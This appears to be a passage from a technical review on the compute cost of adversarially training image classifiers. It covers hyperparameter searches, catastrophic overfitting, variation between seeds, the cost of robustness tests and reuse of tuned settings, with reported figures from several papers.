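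Five trials remove nearly all of the one-step method's advantage over a single PGD run. If compute is counted in operations and the code skips the unused weight gradients, PGD would even need slightly less compute, since the five one-step runs take 8.3 times the operations of a standard training run and the PGD run takes 7.7 times.

The last row supports the one-step method. If both methods need the same number of trials, the ratio stays at 5.5 and the absolute saving grows from 9 standard runs to 45. Tuning therefore changes the ranking only when one method needs more trials or fails more often than the other.

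### The size of the search

In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) trained 19,208 configurations to study how settings affect robust networks. This took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 per configuration. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each run lasted at most 16 epochs.

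Most of their runs start with standard training and then switch to adversarial training, which can save compute. Each phase needs a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size. With two values for each setting, there are eight combinations per phase. The attack's step size, the share of training spent on the adversarial phase and the share of attacked images in each batch have 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 combinations. If the two phases share their settings, the search covers 8 × 40 = 320 combinations. If the team tunes the phases separately, it covers 8 × 8 × 40 = 2,560.

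The larger search brought a modest gain on average. For each network, bound and split between the phases, Mendes and colleagues compared the best shared settings with the best separate ones. Separate tuning reduced the error by 9% on clean images and 5% on attacked images (geometric means). The largest reductions, about 30%, were for ResNet-18 at the larger bounds and with only 30% of the epochs adversarial.

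Their abstract gives much higher figures, up to 80% for clean error and 43% for adversarial error. Those are the largest gains from retuning the adversarial phase across all the settings tested for the standard phase, including poor ones. Someone who already has good shared settings should expect gains closer to the averages.

These percentages are relative, so for a network that misclassifies half of the attacked images, a 5% reduction is 2.5 percentage points. That is more than six times the 0.39-point gap between the best one-step method and averaged PGD in the FastAT Benchmark, so tuning can matter more than the choice between two good methods.

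Some of the gain may be noise. The 2,560 settings include the original 320, so their best result can't be worse than the best of the 320, and random differences between runs would tend to make it better even if separate tuning had no effect. The runs were also short, so the best settings might be different after 100 epochs.

Nobody needs to try all 2,560 settings to find a good one. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned only two hyperparameters, the training bound and the share of attacked images in each batch, on a 30 by 30 grid. They compared grid search, random search and an optimiser that learns from earlier trials. All three came close to their best result after trying about 50 of the 900 combinations, but that still took about 50 adversarial training runs on small networks.

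### Using short attacks to choose settings

A team can save time by testing settings with a short attack and using a long one only for the most promising settings. This works if the settings that do well with FGSM also do well with PGD. Mendes and colleagues measured how closely errors after FGSM training correlated with errors after 20-step PGD training. They then let taKG, an existing optimiser, choose the number of attack steps and epochs for each trial. The table compares this with letting taKG choose only the number of epochs.

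| Network and dataset | Bound in the search | Correlation of FGSM with 20-step PGD | Speed-up of the search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2/255 | above 95% | 1.28 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | above 90% | 1.45 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 8/255 | as low as 53% | 2.1 |

Search time on CIFAR-10 fell from 32 hours to 22. Mendes and colleagues describe this as a saving of about 40%, but it is 31%.

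The search gained most on SVHN, where FGSM results predicted PGD results least well. The optimiser could also use attacks of five or ten steps, whose results always correlated above 80% with those of the 20-step attack. The speed-up may have come from these attacks instead of FGSM, though the published figures do not show which attack lengths produced it. A team that tuned only with FGSM would not have had this option. At the smaller SVHN bound of 4/255, the FGSM correlation was around 70%, which fits the pattern that one-step training becomes less reliable as the bound grows.

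Each FGSM trial also saved less time than expected from the step counts. Under the K + 1 rule, replacing 20 steps with one should cut training time by 90%. On ImageNet, the largest reduction was 83% and the median was 54%, because many configurations attacked only some of the images or used adversarial training for only part of the run.

Mendes and colleagues tested the optimisers by looking up results in their table of finished runs, with 20 random seeds for each optimiser. This is a fair way to compare search strategies, but half of the ImageNet search still corresponds to about 83 hours of training, so a full search would take about a week on one GPU.

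### Step sizes and seeds that make training fail

FGSM with a random start has few settings, which Wong and colleagues count among its advantages, but it is very sensitive to one of them, the attack step size. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs with step sizes between 1/255 and 16/255, using three seeds. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, where it was 46.06% in their main results. Above 11/255, catastrophic overfitting reduced it to 0%.

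If the sweep covered every whole-number step size from 1 to 16, its 48 runs took nearly ten hours. The reported training time is 12 minutes, and one 40-epoch PGD run with the fast recipe took 69 minutes. Someone who trusts the published step size can skip the sweep, but a new dataset or bound would probably require at least a few trials around the expected optimum.

Wong and colleagues also found a way to detect the collapse with little extra compute. After each epoch, the program runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stops if robust accuracy has suddenly dropped. The check takes five gradient computations, compared with 782 for the epoch. With a step of 16/255, it ended the run after 8.8 minutes instead of 12.1, saving about a quarter of the time, and kept a network with 40.38% robust accuracy. But that network's clean accuracy was only 70.93%, compared with 83.81%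 at the best step size, so most users would still want to train again.

Random seeds can affect results as much as settings do. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained the earlier one-step method of Tramèr and colleagues with ten seeds. Its robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so a single run would have revealed almost nothing about its typical result. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

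Newer methods still show large differences between seeds. Pan and Yao ran each method three times for the FastAT Benchmark, and the table gives the resulting accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ELLE is a one-step method that encourages the loss to change linearly around each image.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Seconds per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 | 2,943 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 |
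| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 |

The ELLE figures match two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. If a third of ELLE runs fail, a usable network takes 4,400 seconds on average instead of 2,943, and the advantage over averaged PGD shrinks from a factor of 2.4 to 1.6. Three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but enough to show that the time of a single run understates the time needed to get a usable network. LIET was as consistent as PGD, so the problem lies with particular methods rather than one-step training in general.

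The failed ELLE run would also have been hard to catch. Under ten-step PGD, the three runs averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points, so none can have scored below about 46% and all three would have looked good. Testing with 50-step PGD would have given some warning, because the standard deviation was 8.82 points, which matches one run at about 37%. That score is still far above the roughly 3% under AutoAttack.

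A method can also be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. NU-AT's standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 but 3.29 on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy varied by 14.39. Pan and Yao conclude that stability deserves attention alongside robustness and efficiency.

### The cost of testing

A robustness test repeats the attack from training, usually with many more steps, so it can take longer than fast training. Wong and colleagues used a test with 50 steps and ten restarts, or 500 gradient computations per image. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images therefore require up to 5 million gradient computations, compared with 1.5 million for their six-minute training run. At the same speed, the full test would take about 21 minutes.

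A program can save time by dropping each image as soon as the network misclassifies it. But at a robust accuracy of 45%, 4,500 of the 10,000 test images still go through all 500 gradient computations, and those images alone require 2.25 million. The full test adds at most 9% to ten-step training over 100 epochs, which takes 55 million gradient computations. It adds proportionally more to faster training methods, so leaving it out of the count favours them most.

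Researchers usually avoid running the full AutoAttack test while choosing settings or checkpoints. For the networks in their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack but takes much less compute. They reserved AutoAttack for the networks they trained afterwards. Using a faster attack is sensible when it ranks networks correctly, but it can make a failed network look merely weak, as 50-step PGD did with ELLE.

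Tests on ImageNet are larger. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) write in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that one test with 1,000 PGD steps takes as many forward and backward passes as 100 epochs of training. This does not match their figures. A hundred epochs on 1.28 million images make 128 million passes, so the test set would need 128,000 images. Their results imply 50,000. The attack on one network took 29.1 million steps in total and left 58.15% of the images correctly classified. With 50,000 images, that is almost exactly 1,000 steps for each image still classified correctly.

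With 50,000 images, the test takes at most 50 million passes, or 39 standard epochs. The attacks in their experiments took 21 to 34 million, or 17 to 26 epochs, because the program stopped attacking an image once the network misclassified it. The claim is therefore too high by a factor of at least 2.5, but the cost is still substantial. Wong's 15-epoch ImageNet run took as many gradient computations as 30 standard epochs, fewer than the upper limit for this test. Training the best network of Singh and colleagues took as many as 1,000 standard epochs, so the same test would add only about 4%.

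Doldo and colleagues also found a way to shorten the test without changing its result. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current perturbation, so if the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same steps forever. Their program stores a short code for each perturbation and stops when one recurs. On images that the attack cannot break, a perturbation often recurs within 100 steps.

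| Dataset | Networks tested | Reduction in attack steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one, 90–92% for four |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2% for two, 96% for two |

For four of the five ImageNet networks, the test then took about as many passes as two training epochs. For most networks, running time fell by about the same proportion as the number of steps. But the method works only for plain PGD, and the adaptive versions in AutoAttack do not repeat in this way. On ImageNet, plain PGD came within one point of the published AutoAttack accuracy for all but one network. On CIFAR-100, the differences reached seven points, so a shorter PGD test could not replace AutoAttack there.

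Networks that behave randomly need even longer tests, because one gradient may not represent their average behaviour. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network whose internal units act like coupled oscillators with random starting states in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their main attack averages 20 random samples for each gradient, so every step takes about 20 times as much computation. They also ran PGD with five samples, five restarts and up to 100 steps. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 100-step version would take up to 25 million gradient computations, the same number as 500 epochs of standard training.

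That method avoids adversarial training, so it has no attack steps to slow its training, but it still needs tuning. Increasing the dimension of the oscillators from two to four raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robustness, and Habibi and colleagues describe the range of settings that gave robust networks as narrow.

### Totals for whole projects

Few of the training times in the earlier comparisons come with a total for the whole project. Bartoldson and colleagues do give one. Their 238 training runs took over 10²² operations, and their best network took over 10²¹. These figures suggest that the project took about ten times as much compute as the best run, but the ratio is rough because both are lower bounds.

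The published list of networks and datasets allows a closer estimate. The scaling study used eight network sizes with a combined 971 million weights. Its datasets came from seven image generators, four with five dataset sizes each and three with three each, for a total of 995 million images per network size. If every network was trained on every dataset, the formula 7,822ND gives 7.6 × 10²¹ operations for the 232 runs, about five times the 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for the best network.

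The curves fitted to those runs are a result in their own right, so the runs were not tuning in the ordinary sense. Bartoldson and colleagues tuned learning rates and batch sizes in a separate preliminary study. That study is probably not in the total, since the 232 combinations account for nearly all of the 238 runs, and the paper gives no separate figure for it.

Later papers tend to repeat the smaller number, the compute for training alone. Habibi and colleagues cite over 10²¹ operations as an example of how much compute adversarial training now requires, and they report a much lower figure for training their own network. Both figures are for training a network, so the comparison is consistent in that respect, although they caution that the networks, data and tests differ too much for a matched comparison. The comparison also leaves out the compute each group needed to find its recipe.

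Detailed tables can partly replace a stated compute total. Pan and Yao list the training time of every method on three datasets, with three runs each. If each run used one GPU, the 186 runs took about 340 GPU-hours in total, and one averaged PGD run on CIFAR-10 takes two GPU-hours. The total excludes the final attacks and any runs used to choose the shared recipe.

A total still does not reveal how the result depends on the amount of tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best result one would expect after each number of trials, instead of only the best result they found. The step sizes of Wong and colleagues make a small example. Steps of 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255 gave robust accuracies of 44.01%, 46.06% and 0%. If someone tried the three in random order and kept the best, the expected results would be:

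| Trials | Expected best robust accuracy | Training time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30.0% | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 45.4% | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 46.1% | 37 minutes |

These numbers only illustrate the method, because the three step sizes were picked by hand and are not a random sample of what a user would try. They do show why a single result, 46% in 12 minutes, applies to someone who already knows the right step size. The hypothetical comparison above depends on whether PGD needs fewer trials, which a similar curve for PGD would show.

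### Reusing settings

The main argument for leaving tuning out of the compute total is that one group does the tuning and everyone else can use the result. Fifty trials with a ten-step attack use as much compute as 550 standard runs. If 100 later projects use the same settings, each project's share is 5.5 standard runs, half the compute of a single ten-step run. Published code makes this reuse easy.

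For the record CIFAR-10 network, Bartoldson and colleagues reused most of the 2023 recipe of Wang, Pang and colleagues, including the ten attack steps, the step size, the TRADES loss and weight averaging. They did not have to search for these again, but they needed new trials for the learning rate and batch size, because the best values changed as the dataset grew. They trained on up to 300 million distinct images, and the best learning rate fell from 0.3 for 10 million images or fewer to 0.1 for 300 million.

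Settings carry over less well between datasets. Duesterwald and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and SVHN with 50 combinations of perturbation bound and share of each batch attacked, running each combination ten times. In their later search, the most robust settings attacked 86% of each batch on MNIST but only 48% on SVHN. They conclude that no single setting suits every case. The difference may come partly from the networks, because they used a different one for each dataset and the SVHN network was too small to learn from the strongest attacks.

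The best setting also depends on the user. On SVHN, the most robust setting reached 40.0% accuracy on attacked images and 70.9% on clean ones. When Duesterwald and colleagues limited the drop in clean accuracy from standard training to 14 points, their search found a setting that reached 38.3% on attacked images and 85.6% on clean ones. Many users would prefer the second network, but they would not have found it by copying the most robust setting.

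Reusing one method's settings for another can also make a comparison between them unfair. Wong and colleagues tuned free training separately on CIFAR-10, but they considered ImageNet too large for the same kind of search. So in their fixed-budget comparison on ImageNet, they ran free training with settings chosen for FGSM.
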